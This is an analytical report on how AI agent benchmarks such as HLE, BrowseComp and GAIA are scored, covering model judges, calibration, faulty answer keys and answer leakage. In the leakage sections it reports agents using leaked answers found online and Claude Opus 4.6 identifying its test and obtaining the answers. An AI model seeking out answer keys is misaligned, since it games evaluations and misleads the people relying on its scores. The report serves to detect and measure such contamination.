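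The comparison is usually easier on BrowseComp because most answers are names, titles, dates or numbers. Some evaluators don't use a judge. EvalScope, a software package for running benchmarks, uses one on BrowseComp by default but also offers exact matching after tidying the answers.

The choice of judge varies too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, publishes its own version of BrowseComp, in which the tested model marks its own answers unless the user picks another judge. Aji and colleagues also let each model mark itself on HyperBrowseComp, but in a fresh session that contained only the question, the response and the accepted answers. Their instructions to the judge are shorter than HLE's and omit the margin of error for numerical answers and the ban on solving the problem. They counted an answer as wrong if the judge's output contained no readable verdict.

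### What happens when the judge changes

To test whether models favoured their own answers when marking them, Aji and colleagues had three other models re-mark 3,384 responses. Average accuracy was 21.4% under the original verdicts. It rose by 0.5 points with Gemini 3.7 Flash as judge, and fell by 0.5 with GLM-4.7 and by 0.8 with Kimi K2 Thinking. Each judge agreed with the original verdict on about 99% of responses, so there is little sign of favouritism. The most lenient and strictest judges still differed by 1.3 points, which is enough to reverse a close ranking if two developers use different judges.

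Chen and colleagues compared three ways of marking the same responses on BrowseComp-Plus. Substring match accepts a response if it contains the answer key word for word. The table shows results for agents that used the better of the two main retrievers.

| Agent | Substring match | GPT-4.1 as judge | Qwen3-32B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.18% | 70.12% | 71.69% |
| o3 | 60.48% | 63.49% | 65.90% |
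| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.73% | 36.75% | 37.35% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 33.13% | 36.14% | 36.75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.46% | 35.42% | 36.39% |

GPT-5 loses 41 of the 830 questions, almost five points, under substring match. Many of these answers were probably correct but written in a different form, since Chen and colleagues found on inspection that the judge handled such differences better. Substring match can also be too lenient, because a response may mention the right answer as a candidate but give a different final answer. This may be why SearchR1-32B, a weaker agent, scored higher with substring match (11.8%) than with GPT-4.1 as judge (10.4%).

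Chen and colleagues consider the three methods consistent, and the large gaps between agents do hold under all three, but the small ones don't. As an agent, GPT-4.1 scores higher than both Claude models under substring match but lower than both with either judge. Switching the judge from GPT-4.1 to Qwen3-32B also raises o3's score by 2.4 points for the same answers.

### How often judges are wrong

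Comparing model judges with people is a better test than comparing them with each other, since judges that agree may be making the same mistakes. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about legislation, two researchers marked GPT-4o's answers and compared their verdicts with those of a model judge. The researchers accepted 72.0% of the answers, and the judge accepted 62.1%. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that the researchers considered correct, often because they were accurate but not specific enough, and accepted 3% of those that the researchers considered wrong.

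The same judge can raise some scores and lower others. With those error rates, a system that answers 5% of questions correctly would score about 7%, because the judge would accept a few of its many wrong answers. A system that answers 72% correctly would score about 62%. These errors would make the gap between weak and strong systems look smaller than it is.

Other judges are mainly too lenient. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges and found that 60% to 65% of the best three judges' errors were wrong answers marked as correct. They also rejected some correct solutions, written in unusual notation, to competition mathematics problems, which could easily happen on HLE.

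Long answers are harder to judge. In *MSQA* (2025), a benchmark of graduate-level materials science, GPT-4o agreed with people on only about 77% of the answers. The smaller GPT-4o-mini often accepted long or vague answers, and it missed an error where a model described a solid electrolyte as an anode material. BrowseComp and HLE avoid much of this problem by asking for short answers. But an agreement rate measured on names and dates may overstate how often a judge would agree with people on HLE's formulas.

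### Measuring whether confidence is justified

HLE and BrowseComp both prompt the model to state its confidence in each answer, so researchers can check whether that confidence is justified. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration error measures the gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy.

HLE uses the root-mean-square (RMS) version. Researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, with similar stated confidence. For each bin *b*, they calculate the average confidence *c* and the share of correct answers *a*, then combine the gaps:

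RMS calibration error = √( Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × (*a*_b − *c*_b)² )

Here *n*_b is the number of answers in the bin and *N* is the total. Squaring makes large gaps count for more. The following example has 100 answers in three bins.

| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Share of answers × gap² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 20% | 70 points | 0.5 × 0.7² = 0.245 |
| 30 | 60% | 10% | 50 points | 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.075 |
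| 20 | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.002 |

The last column adds up to 0.322. The square root of that sum is 0.57, so the calibration error is 57%. The model's answers are right 15% of the time, but its stated confidence averages 67%. Most of the error comes from the first bin, where stated confidence is close to 100% and the answers are usually wrong.

The *Nature* paper reports calibration errors of 89% for GPT-4o, 83% for o1, 72% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% for GPT-5. All of these are high, and GPT-4o's score means that it was usually wrong while giving confidence ratings near 100%.

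Part of GPT-5's improvement in calibration error comes from its higher accuracy. A model whose stated confidence was 92% on every question would have a calibration error of 89% at GPT-4o's accuracy of 2.7%, and 67% at GPT-5's accuracy of 25.3%. GPT-5's error is lower than 67%, so its stated confidence must also have become more realistic.

The wording of the prompt also affects calibration error, which counts both too little confidence and too much. When Scale AI asked models to explain their confidence as well as their answers on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, o3's calibration error fell from 24% to 9% while its accuracy stayed the same. The model didn't give the explanations, but it stopped reporting confidence below 50% for answers that were nearly always right.

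### Calibration in browsing agents

In OpenAI's first BrowseComp results, GPT-4o's calibration error rose from 69% without browsing to 82% with it, while its accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. Browsing evidently increased the model's confidence more than its accuracy.

When the UK AI Security Institute repeated the test without browsing, GPT-4o's accuracy was almost the same as in OpenAI's test, but its calibration error was 56% instead of 69%. OpenAI hadn't published its formula, so the institute used expected calibration error, which averages the gaps without squaring them and gives 52% instead of 57% in the example above. With the same bins, expected calibration error can never exceed the RMS version, so the formula may explain some of the difference. Calibration errors from different groups are comparable only if the groups used the same formula.

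Newer models didn't generally become more overconfident when they searched. Chen and colleagues measured the following calibration errors on BrowseComp-Plus, using HLE's method.

| Model | Without search | With BM25 | With Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 69% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 52% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 14% | 9% |
| o3 | 14% | 13% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 12% | 22% | 13% |

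Search lowered the calibration error of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, and the better retriever lowered it further. Without search, Claude Opus 4 answered only 2.4% of the questions correctly but was well calibrated, which means it usually reported low confidence. Its calibration error rose by ten points with the weaker retriever, so misleading or incomplete search results can make a model report too much confidence.

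A model can have a low calibration error even if its stated confidence doesn't help users tell which answers to trust. For example, a model that is right 3% of the time and always states 3% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it gives its correct and wrong answers the same confidence. Princeton's *Benchmark* page on GAIA therefore also reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

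Calibration and AUROC can rank agents differently. Among the 15 agents on the page, calibration scores range from 0.38 to 0.97, where higher is better. The most accurate agent, at 79%, has a fairly good calibration score of 0.79 but an AUROC of only 0.57, so its confidence hardly separates right answers from wrong ones. The agent with the worst calibration has an AUROC of 0.73. It is far too confident overall, but a user could still use its confidence to help judge which answers are more likely to be right.

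### What the final answer leaves out

A final answer doesn't show how well the agent worked. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) used records of 117 GAIA runs in which experts had marked every error. The experts found 570 errors, almost five per run, and rated 270 of them as high-impact.

The agent may also have found the answer in a way the test was meant to rule out. In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, a company checked its GAIA runs for pages that contain or derive from the benchmark. In seven of the runs it had selected for its score, the agent had opened such pages, and GAIA's program had marked all seven correct. Counting them as failures lowers the score from 124 correct answers to 117.

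Agents get no credit for citing good sources either. Chen and colleagues asked agents to cite their evidence and compared the citations with the documents that people had approved. With the better retriever, gpt-oss-120B and Claude Opus 4 each found about half of the evidence. gpt-oss-120B answered more questions correctly (43% against 36%), but Claude cited more of the evidence (37% against 29%). Claude might therefore be more useful to someone who has to check the answers, despite its lower score.

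A lucky guess gets full credit. If an agent finds three candidates that fit most of a BrowseComp question's clues, one of them correct, and picks at random, it has a one-in-three chance of getting the same credit as an agent that checked every clue.

None of the three tests rewards an agent for admitting that it doesn't know. HLE's judge records "None" when a response contains no final answer, and the question counts as wrong. Most users would prefer an agent that answers half the questions correctly and declines the rest over one that answers half correctly and makes up answers to the rest, but both score 50%.

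This marking rule encourages guessing. If an agent's best candidate has a 10% chance of being right, answering scores a tenth of a point on average and declining scores nothing. If each wrong answer lost a point, the agent would do better to decline whenever its chance of being right was below 50%. Some harnesses also prompt agents to guess. When an agent reached the 25-step limit on HyperBrowseComp, the harness prompted it to give its best final answer using what it had already found.

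Stated confidence partly makes up for this, because an agent can label a guess as a guess. But the label doesn't affect accuracy, the headline figure. By contrast, Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test scores accuracy and the rate of made-up answers separately.

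## Wrong and disputed answer keys, and the ceiling they put on scores

All three benchmarks grade answers against a key, so a system that answers a question correctly loses the point if the key is wrong. Wrong keys therefore limit how high a system can score if it has never seen the answers.

### How a wrong key caps an honest score

Suppose a share *e* of a test's keys is wrong, and a system can answer a share *a* of the questions correctly. If it is equally good at the questions with wrong keys but never matches those keys, its score is

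score = *a* × (1 − *e*)

A perfect system has *a* = 1, so the most it can score is 1 − *e*.

HLE's organisers estimate that experts dispute 15.4% of the public answer keys, or 385 of 2,500. If all of those keys were wrong, a perfect system would score 84.6%. A system that could answer 60% of the questions would score 50.8%, and one that could answer 5% would score 4.2%. Wrong keys therefore made little difference when models scored below 10%, but they matter more as models improve.

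Wrong answer keys also distort calibration. A system that answered every question correctly with 100% confidence would still have a calibration error of 15.4%.

A system that scores above the true ceiling has matched some wrong keys. If 385 HLE keys were wrong, a system scoring 95% would have matched at least 260 of them. A few matches could come from luck on multiple-choice questions, a lenient judge, or making the same mistake as the question's writer. A system would be very unlikely to reproduce hundreds of wrong names, numbers and formulas this way, so the most likely explanation would be that it had learned the answer key.

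A system can also learn the answer key and still score below the ceiling. A more sensitive check is to score the system only on questions whose keys are known to be wrong, where a good system should do badly. This check needs a reliable list of wrong keys, and experts disagree about which keys are wrong.

### Why a disputed key may still be right

An expert who disagrees with an answer key may have found an error, read an ambiguous question differently, or made a mistake. A perfect system loses the whole point if the key is wrong, half a point on average if the question has two equally natural readings, and nothing if the expert was mistaken. If a third of HLE's disputed questions were of each kind, the ceiling would be 92.3%, not 84.6%.

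The ceiling could also be lower than 84.6%, because auditors can overlook errors. With a random sample of 200 questions, a rate of 15.4% has a margin of error of about five points, so even if every disputed key were wrong, the ceiling could be from about 80% to 90%. A score of 88% on HLE would therefore not be good evidence that a model had learned the answer key.

### FutureHouse's review of chemistry and biology

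FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, made the best-known challenge to HLE's answers in 2025. It noticed errors while testing its agents on HLE's chemistry and biology questions. It then had experts in both fields examine the answers to the questions without images, along with the reasoning the question writers had supplied. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the review combined human judgment with AI-backed analysis.

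FutureHouse found that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. It blamed incentives that rewarded writers for questions that models failed, and reviews that lasted only a few minutes per question. It also released a smaller set of vetted questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

The 29% applies only to chemistry, biology and medicine, which together make up 18% of HLE, or about 450 questions. If FutureHouse's rate held for all of them, about 130 answers, or 5% of the whole test, would conflict with the literature. The review doesn't show how many answers are wrong in mathematics, the largest subject.

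### The organisers' reply

The organisers published their own figures in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. They recruited students from top US universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. When a student flagged an error, the student, the question's author and the organisers discussed it until they agreed.

This first audit revealed common types of faulty question, such as those that were open-ended or relied on rounded numbers, and pointed to contributors who had few questions accepted. The organisers looked for similar problems in the rest of the dataset and removed or revised the affected questions. They then audited a new sample of 200 and reached the final estimate of 15.4%, which they consider similar to the rates of other well-known benchmarks.

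They also commissioned a review of biology, chemistry and health questions in response to FutureHouse's criticism. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers when several of them reviewed each question. The rate rose to 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count an answer as disputed.

| Who counted | Questions | What counts as disputed | Share | Ceiling if all disputed keys are wrong |
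|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, without images | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% | 71% |
| HLE's organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one reviewer disagrees | 25% | 75% |
| HLE's organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement after review by several experts | about 18% | about 82% |
| HLE's organisers | Whole public set | Disagreement after discussion with the author | 15.4% | 84.6% |

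The organisers give three reasons why a single reviewer may be wrong to reject an answer:

- A reviewer may not know a crucial fact. In several cases, one reviewer found something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed the answer.
- Some questions draw on the contributor's own experiments, so the literature may not contain the answer.
- Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers looked for a source that proved one answer correct.

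### How much of each argument holds

The difference between FutureHouse's 29% and the organisers' 18% seems to come mostly from how many experts have to object. The organisers say that a rule requiring only one expert to object is close to FutureHouse's method, and the 25% they get with it is just below the lower end of FutureHouse's range.

Neither rule is clearly better. Suppose three experts check each question, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound answer. At least one will object to 14% of the sound answers (1 − 0.95³), so the single-dissenter rule would greatly overstate the number of errors. Two or more will object to fewer than 1%. But if each expert has only a 50% chance of noticing a wrong answer, requiring a majority would miss half of the errors, while the single-dissenter rule would miss 12.5%.

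FutureHouse was right that HLE contained many doubtful answers, since even the organisers' more cautious method found problems with nearly one in five answers in these subjects. But calling 29% of the answers wrong is too strong, because published papers can contradict each other and a contributor may know of a newer or better experiment.

The organisers' first argument, that one reviewer can miss decisive evidence, is convincing. Letting question writers respond is also reasonable, though they had a stake in keeping their questions, because an accepted question could earn them a prize and co-authorship of the paper.

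Their second argument is weaker. A contributor's unpublished result may well be true, but if other experts can't check it, nobody can tell it apart from a mistake. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own description of HLE, in which every question has a solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable". The third argument can apply only to the multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of HLE.

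### A recheck of all 2,500 questions

In February 2026, researchers at Alibaba, including the team behind its Qwen models, published a much larger review. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked every public question and sorted them into three groups:

| Group | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without changes | 668 | 27% |
| Revised, then accepted | 1,143 | 46% |
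| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Outside experts first judged each question, its answer and the reasoning behind it. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and the researchers compared their answers with the key. Internal reviewers then accepted a question unchanged only if they saw no problem with the question or the answer.

For questions that seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections that kept each question's original purpose. Models generated further repairs, and internal experts chose among the proposals or combined them.

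This doesn't mean that 73% of HLE's keys are wrong. Many revisions corrected only the written reasoning, which has no effect on scores, and others fixed notation. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the mixed group of other subjects make up 22% of HLE, or about 550 questions, so many of the 689 uncertain questions may be classed that way only because nobody tried to repair them.

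The published scores allow an estimate of how many revisions affected marking. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on all the questions without images, and 38.04 points on those whose wording or answer had changed. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 26% of the questions without images (9.95/38.04). Most other models' scores give nearly the same figure. It is well above 15.4%, but it includes questions that had the right answer and unclear wording.

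Most of the faulty answers the researchers found were incorrect, rather than incomplete or badly formatted. Incorrect answers made up between about 70% and 97% of the answer faults in each of the five subjects. In one physics question, a sign error produced a negative value for a quantity that must be positive. A chemistry question used incorrect molecular masses, which left its equations with no solution.

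A computer science example is less clear-cut. In speculative decoding, one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question is what share of the draft is accepted if the same model does both jobs. The original answer was less than 100%, because graphics chips use different routines for drafting and checking, which give slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory. The contributor may have been describing what happens on real hardware, the kind of practical knowledge that HLE's organisers wanted to include. The wording would need to specify whether the question is about theory or real hardware.

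The use of models in the review is another reason for caution. If reviewers were more willing to accept a correction because several models had given the same answer, the new key will agree with models more often, including when they share a mistake. The models' higher scores on the corrected questions are therefore weaker evidence for the corrections than they seem. The review may also have favored easier questions when selecting the 668 it accepted, since questions whose answers no model could reproduce were more likely to raise doubts.

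A match with a faulty key does not prove that a model cheated. In the review, models matched the original key 8% to 20% of the time on questions whose wording or answer later needed changes. Some of those keys were correct all along, and models could have matched others by guessing among the options.

### The organisers' own revisions

The organisers have also changed HLE since its release. They checked each error report by hand, consulting the question's author when appropriate. According to Scale AI, they replaced some of the questions they removed with others from a backup pool. The current 2,500 questions therefore include some that were not in the original 3,000, so scores on the two versions are not strictly comparable.

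In the *Nature* paper, the organisers also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would update regularly with corrections and new questions. They meant it for researchers to switch to once models reached the original's "noise ceiling", the point where faulty questions prevent further gains. Regular updates can raise the ceiling, but a score on a changing test is meaningful only if reported with the date or version of the questions.

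HLE-Diamond is a fixed set of 1,000 questions. Half test reasoning and half test knowledge, so the mix no longer depends on how many questions each field contributed. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* calls the set "refined and updated". The Center for AI Safety appears to be its publisher, because the page links to HLE's official website and to a dataset under "cais", the name the center also uses for the original HLE.

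HLE-Diamond has 272 questions with images, while the original public set has 342. If all 1,000 HLE-Diamond questions came from that set, the selection kept 80% of the questions with images but only 34% of those without. Either the selection strongly favoured questions with images, or "updated" means that some of the questions are new. The description doesn't give an error rate, so readers can't calculate the new ceiling.

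Artificial Analysis gives HLE-Diamond a 10% weight in its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, and lists the original HLE as a legacy evaluation. No model had come close to the original's estimated ceiling. The highest score Artificial Analysis reported on the original's 2,158 questions without images was 55.5%, by Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback. If 15.4% of those questions had wrong keys, that score would correspond to answering about 66% of the questions correctly.

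Removing faulty questions makes the score more accurate on average, but having fewer questions makes small differences between models harder to detect. For a model that scores about 50%, the margin of error from the choice of questions is about 3.1 points on 1,000 questions, compared with 2.1 on 2,158.

### GAIA: repaired questions and disappearing pages

GAIA repaired or removed the third of its draft questions that failed validation. Some faulty questions probably remain, but GAIA's results put a rough upper limit on their number.

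The best system on the withheld questions in June 2026 matched 281 of 301 answer keys. If it had not seen the answers and matched no wrong keys by chance, at most 20 keys (6.6%) can be wrong or impossible to match. By the same reasoning, up to 12% of Level 3 keys could be faulty, since the system scored 87.8% there. The higher limit at Level 3 fits the validation results, in which Level 3 drafts were the most likely to be faulty, but the system may also have missed more of those questions because they take more steps.

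If most of the remaining 20 questions have faulty answer keys, the best agents have already reached the ceiling. Outsiders can't check these keys because the answers are withheld to keep them from leaking. They can check only the keys to the 165 public questions.

GAIA's questions can also become impossible to answer while their keys stay correct. If a small website closes and nobody has archived it, the evidence is gone, and only a model trained on the page could answer. But an agent can still answer the question about butterfat in 2020 after the Wikipedia article changes, because Wikipedia keeps old versions of its pages. If the registry with the acne trial removed its "Tabular View", an agent could probably find the enrolment figure elsewhere on the site.

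Comparisons with people become less fair as the web pages needed to answer the questions disappear. GAIA's human score of 92% dates from 2023, when the annotators could open those pages. An agent tested now may face some questions that even a careful person could no longer answer.

### BrowseComp: rival answers and ageing clues

The clearest estimate for BrowseComp is from Zhao, Chen and colleagues, who found 10 errors in 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions. That 5% error rate would put the ceiling on scores at about 95%, but with a sample this small the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. OpenAI's human trainers disagreed with the answer key on 13.6% of the questions they believed they had solved. This is a looser limit on the error rate because it includes the trainers' own mistakes.

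The full BrowseComp may have a higher error rate than BrowseComp-Plus, because it includes the 436 questions that BrowseComp-Plus leaves out, many of them for lack of evidence. An answer can be correct even if a supporting document is missing, but answers that nobody has managed to confirm are more likely to be wrong.

BrowseComp-Plus's fixed document collection can also leave out rival answers. GPT-4.1 matched 93.5% of the answer keys when it received all the evidence for each question, so at most 6.5% of the keys were impossible to match from that evidence. But the annotators chose those documents because they supported the key, so this result doesn't rule out rival answers elsewhere on the web.

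The number of rival answers found depends on how hard someone looks. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues searched for them deliberately and narrowed 17 of their 80 adapted BrowseComp questions, or 21%. That figure isn't an error rate for the original test, because they had moved the questions to a different collection of documents, and a question may need narrowing even if its answer key is right. The result does suggest that checks which only confirm the expected answer will miss many ambiguous questions.

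A question can also gain a second correct answer after it is written. OpenAI's writers chose answers that were unlikely to change, but new people and events can come to fit the clues. In the invented question about a limpet paper, one clue is that the second author later ran for a town council, and the second author of another paper could still do the same.

Suppose each of the last four clues at first fits one paper in twenty. If the council clue later fits one in ten, the chance that another paper fits them all rises from about 12% to about 22%. The writer could prevent this by adding "before 2025" to the clue, much as GAIA's writers added dates to facts that might change.

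## How answers leak through training data and through live search

Leaked answers can raise any system's score, unlike wrong answer keys, which lower a good system's score. An answer can leak through training, if the model's training text included it, or through live search, if an agent finds it on a web page during the test. The second kind of leak is called search-time contamination.

In a closed-book run of HLE, the model can't open any pages, so answers can leak only through training data. When HLE is run with tools, they can also leak through live search. BrowseComp and most GAIA questions need the live web, so evaluators can't prevent leaks through search by turning it off.

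An agent can easily find a copy of a question by accident. Search engines tend to rank pages higher when they share words with the query, and agents usually take their queries from the question. An agent that searched for the clues in the invented limpet question might see a copy of the question and its answer ahead of any page about lighthouse keepers. It would then have the answer without doing the search the question was meant to test.

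### Leaks through training

The public questions of all three tests were online early enough for recent models to have learned them. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.6 on public web data up to May 2025. That was 18 months after GAIA came out, four months after HLE and one month after BrowseComp. The company tries to keep test material out of its training data but calls this "not an exact science". It is concerned that leaks may have inflated the model's 99.8% score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students.

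Filters that look for the exact wording of a question miss paraphrases. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which a fairly small model matched GPT-4 on a test after training on reworded versions of the test's questions. The paper also notes that outsiders can't inspect most companies' training data, so they often can't tell whether a model has seen a test.

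Exposure doesn't always raise scores. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) looked for questions from six multiple-choice tests in web pages of the kind used for training. Between 1% and 47% of the questions had leaked, depending on the test. Leaks generally came with much higher accuracy on the ARC and HellaSwag tests, but made little difference on MMLU.

### Private questions, withheld answers and encryption

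The table gives a rough judgment of how well each protection works against the two kinds of leak.

| Protection | Where it applies | Against leaks through training | Against leaks through search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private questions | HLE's two private sets | Strong | Strong |
| Withheld answers | About 300 GAIA questions | Fairly strong | Fairly strong |
| Encrypted answers | BrowseComp | Partial | Partial |
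| Marker string | HLE and some other tests | Weak | None |
| Blocklist | Chosen by the evaluator | None | Partial |

HLE's private questions are the best protected, but most developers report scores on the public set. Comparing a model's scores on the two sets can reveal a leak only after it has happened, and only if it is large. If a model scores about 50% on the 2,500 public questions and is also tested on a private set of 500, chance alone could make the two scores differ by almost five points. The comparison would therefore catch heavy memorization but could miss a leak that raised the public score by two or three points. Testing a commercial model also means sending the private questions to the company that runs it.

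GAIA publishes about 300 questions without their answers, so anyone can work the answers out. At the annotators' average of 10.5 minutes per question, one person could answer them all in about 53 hours, with some mistakes. A developer could also find answers through the leaderboard by changing one answer, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found 19 GAIA submissions using GPT-4.1 that were marked as tests, though nothing suggests that developers used them to find answers.

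The public questions behind many GAIA scores, including those on Princeton's *GAIA Benchmark* page, don't have even this protection.

BrowseComp is released in full with an encrypted answer key, according to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026). This keeps the answers from appearing as readable text in search results or training data. But everyone who runs the test needs to decrypt the key, and the protection ends once someone posts a readable copy or prints a solved question in a paper.

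Keeping a test secret also doesn't stop a model from training on the documents its questions were written from. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five kinds of contamination and argue that a private test set prevents only one, in which the test questions enter the training data. Whether remembering a source document is a problem depends on what the test is meant to measure. A model that remembers a paper on hummingbird anatomy has the knowledge that HLE tests, but one that remembers the limpet paper can skip the search that BrowseComp tests.

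Another of the five kinds is training on new questions that follow the same pattern as the test. Training agents on machine-written search puzzles may raise their BrowseComp scores more than it improves their ability to do ordinary research. To check for this, Angulo and colleagues propose changing details in a question, such as names and numbers, but not the skill it requires, then comparing scores on the two versions.

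### Marker strings and blocklists

A canary string is a distinctive piece of text that a test's makers put in its files. Developers can search their training data for the string and leave out any document that contains it. This works only if developers check and every copy of the test keeps the string. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (*Search-Time Data Contamination*, 2025) found that many copies on Hugging Face had no canary string and that some uploaders had removed it from HLE's files. Hugging Face restricts access to the official HLE files, but people who had access had posted unrestricted copies.

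Evaluators use blocklists to stop an agent from opening certain pages during a test, which marker strings can't do. Anthropic published the 27-pattern blocklist it used for HLE. Its tools block any page whose address contains one of the patterns, ignoring capitalization and slashes. Some patterns cover entire websites, including Hugging Face, HLE's own site and several where students share study materials. Others cover single pages, such as a post on X and a discussion on Hacker News.

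This approach can block too much or too little. An agent that can't open Hugging Face loses access to legitimate information there about AI models. One pattern blocks addresses containing "last-exam", but a copy on an unlisted site could get through if its address used an underscore instead of the hyphen or didn't mention the test.

Telling the agent not to look for the answers is not a reliable alternative. Angulo and colleagues exclude such instructions from their list of controls because an instruction works only if the agent follows it.

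### Scale AI's study of search agents

In May and June 2025, Han and colleagues at Scale AI, which helped create HLE, ran three of Perplexity's search agents on HLE, SimpleQA and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. They didn't use GAIA or BrowseComp. They recorded every source the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if a source was a Hugging Face page with the test's name in its URL.

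| Agent | HLE | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.4% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.4% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.4% | 1.0% | 4.2% |

In some of these cases, the leaked answer appeared in the agent's reasoning, and one agent dropped its own calculation in favour of it. On HLE, Sonar Pro's accuracy was more than 10 points higher on contaminated questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research's was about 20 points higher. There was no such gap on GPQA.

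The contaminated questions might have been easier than the others, so the researchers ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on these questions fell by about 15%, which suggests that the leaks had helped. The effect on the whole test was small. Even a drop of 15 percentage points would mean about 13 fewer correct answers on Sonar Pro's 84 contaminated HLE questions, lowering its overall score by about half a point.

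The method could undercount because it missed copies on other websites. It could also overcount, because it would flag a Hugging Face page about athletes: "athlete" contains the letters "hle". The 3.4% figure doesn't apply to every agent. Han and colleagues also tested search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved pages from Hugging Face, possibly because their tools couldn't read its dataset previews.

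Sonar Deep Research scored about three times as high on HLE with search as without it. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a little of this gain, but the score fell noticeably when the researchers limited search to pages from before HLE's release. Some of the excluded pages may have contained leaked answers, while others may have been useful new research. The date filter was also imperfect because it relied on each page's recorded date.

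Han and colleagues recommended evaluating search agents on tests designed for searching, such as BrowseComp, instead of HLE. Scores on those tests are more relevant to what the agents are for, but the answers can still leak.

### Leaks outside Hugging Face

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for leaks on any website. The researchers ran an Alibaba agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six sets of medical questions and used a language model to check whether the retrieved pages revealed the answers. In one case, the agent found an answer on Chegg, a study-help site, and used it instead of its own reasoning.

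The agent found leaked answers to 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older test based on medical exams, but to only 3 of 149 HLE questions (2%). The MedMCQA rate shows how many answers can leak when a test stays public for years, but it is a poor guide to GAIA or BrowseComp because exam questions get copied onto many study sites.

The study concludes that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, the figure it gives for HLE. That figure appears to come from comparing the agent's 24.8% on all 149 questions with its 20.8% on the 77 whose search results contained no suspicious address. But for 66 of the other 72 questions, the only sign of contamination was a suspicious address, which could be any page on a site such as GitHub. The three leaked answers that the researchers detected can account for at most two percentage points. The researchers may have missed others, since their detector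 found only 83% of the leaks that people identified in another question set.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* also found leaks by having a language model search agents' logs for shortcuts and other problems, then checking a sample of the results by hand. On AssistantBench, a test of everyday web research, it found eight cases in which agents came across the reference answer on Hugging Face or in a research paper.

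For one question, an agent had to find the closest place to eat near a state park in Connecticut that was still open at 11 p.m. on Wednesdays. It found the question on Hugging Face with the answer, McDonald's, and then searched for the opening hours to confirm it. In another run, an agent found its question in a benchmark file, recognized what the file was and went on looking for the answer elsewhere. A list of the pages an agent opened therefore can't show whether it used a leaked answer.

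The project also found that the prompt of an agent supplied with TAU-bench, a customer-service test, included examples from the test. It discovered this leak only after paying for the runs, and then excluded the results. A blocklist would not have helped, because the agent had the examples before it started.

The project's search for shortcuts did not include its GAIA logs. It publishes those logs, however, so other researchers can check them.

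### The correction to Claude Opus 4.6's score

Anthropic's correction for Claude Opus 4.6 directly measures how much leaks changed a BrowseComp score. The company first reported 86.81% for several copies of the model working together. In March 2026, an improved check found that 11 of the 1,266 answers came from leaked material. Anthropic added the sources to its blocklist and reran those 11 questions. The model still answered 8 correctly, so the score fell by three answers, to 86.57%.

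In two cases the model worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answers.

Rerunning the questions estimates what the model would have scored without the leaks. If Anthropic had instead marked all 11 answers wrong, the score would have been 85.9%. It applied that stricter rule to the best single-agent run, where the improved check found three leaks that an earlier one had missed, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. Anthropic did not recheck its other single-agent runs, which had smaller budgets.

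The effect was small partly because Opus 4.6 could answer most of the questions anyway. A leak can help a weaker agent more. If an agent that normally solves 30% of BrowseComp found the answers to 11 typical questions, it would gain about eight correct answers, or 0.6 percentage points.

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* reports that nearly 6% of the correct answers in the GAIA runs it checked came from runs that had opened leaked pages, compared with 1% for Opus 4.6. This may overstate the effect, because the paper didn't test whether its agent could have answered those questions without those pages.

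### Scores without a check

The measured effects on BrowseComp and HLE are too small to explain large differences between systems, but they could change the ranking of systems with nearly equal scores. They were also measured on only a few agents. A later run of the same model can find pages that didn't exist before, so the makers of a test can't certify in advance that it is free of search-time contamination. For the same reason, Angulo and colleagues argue that evaluators should check every run and report the result with the score.

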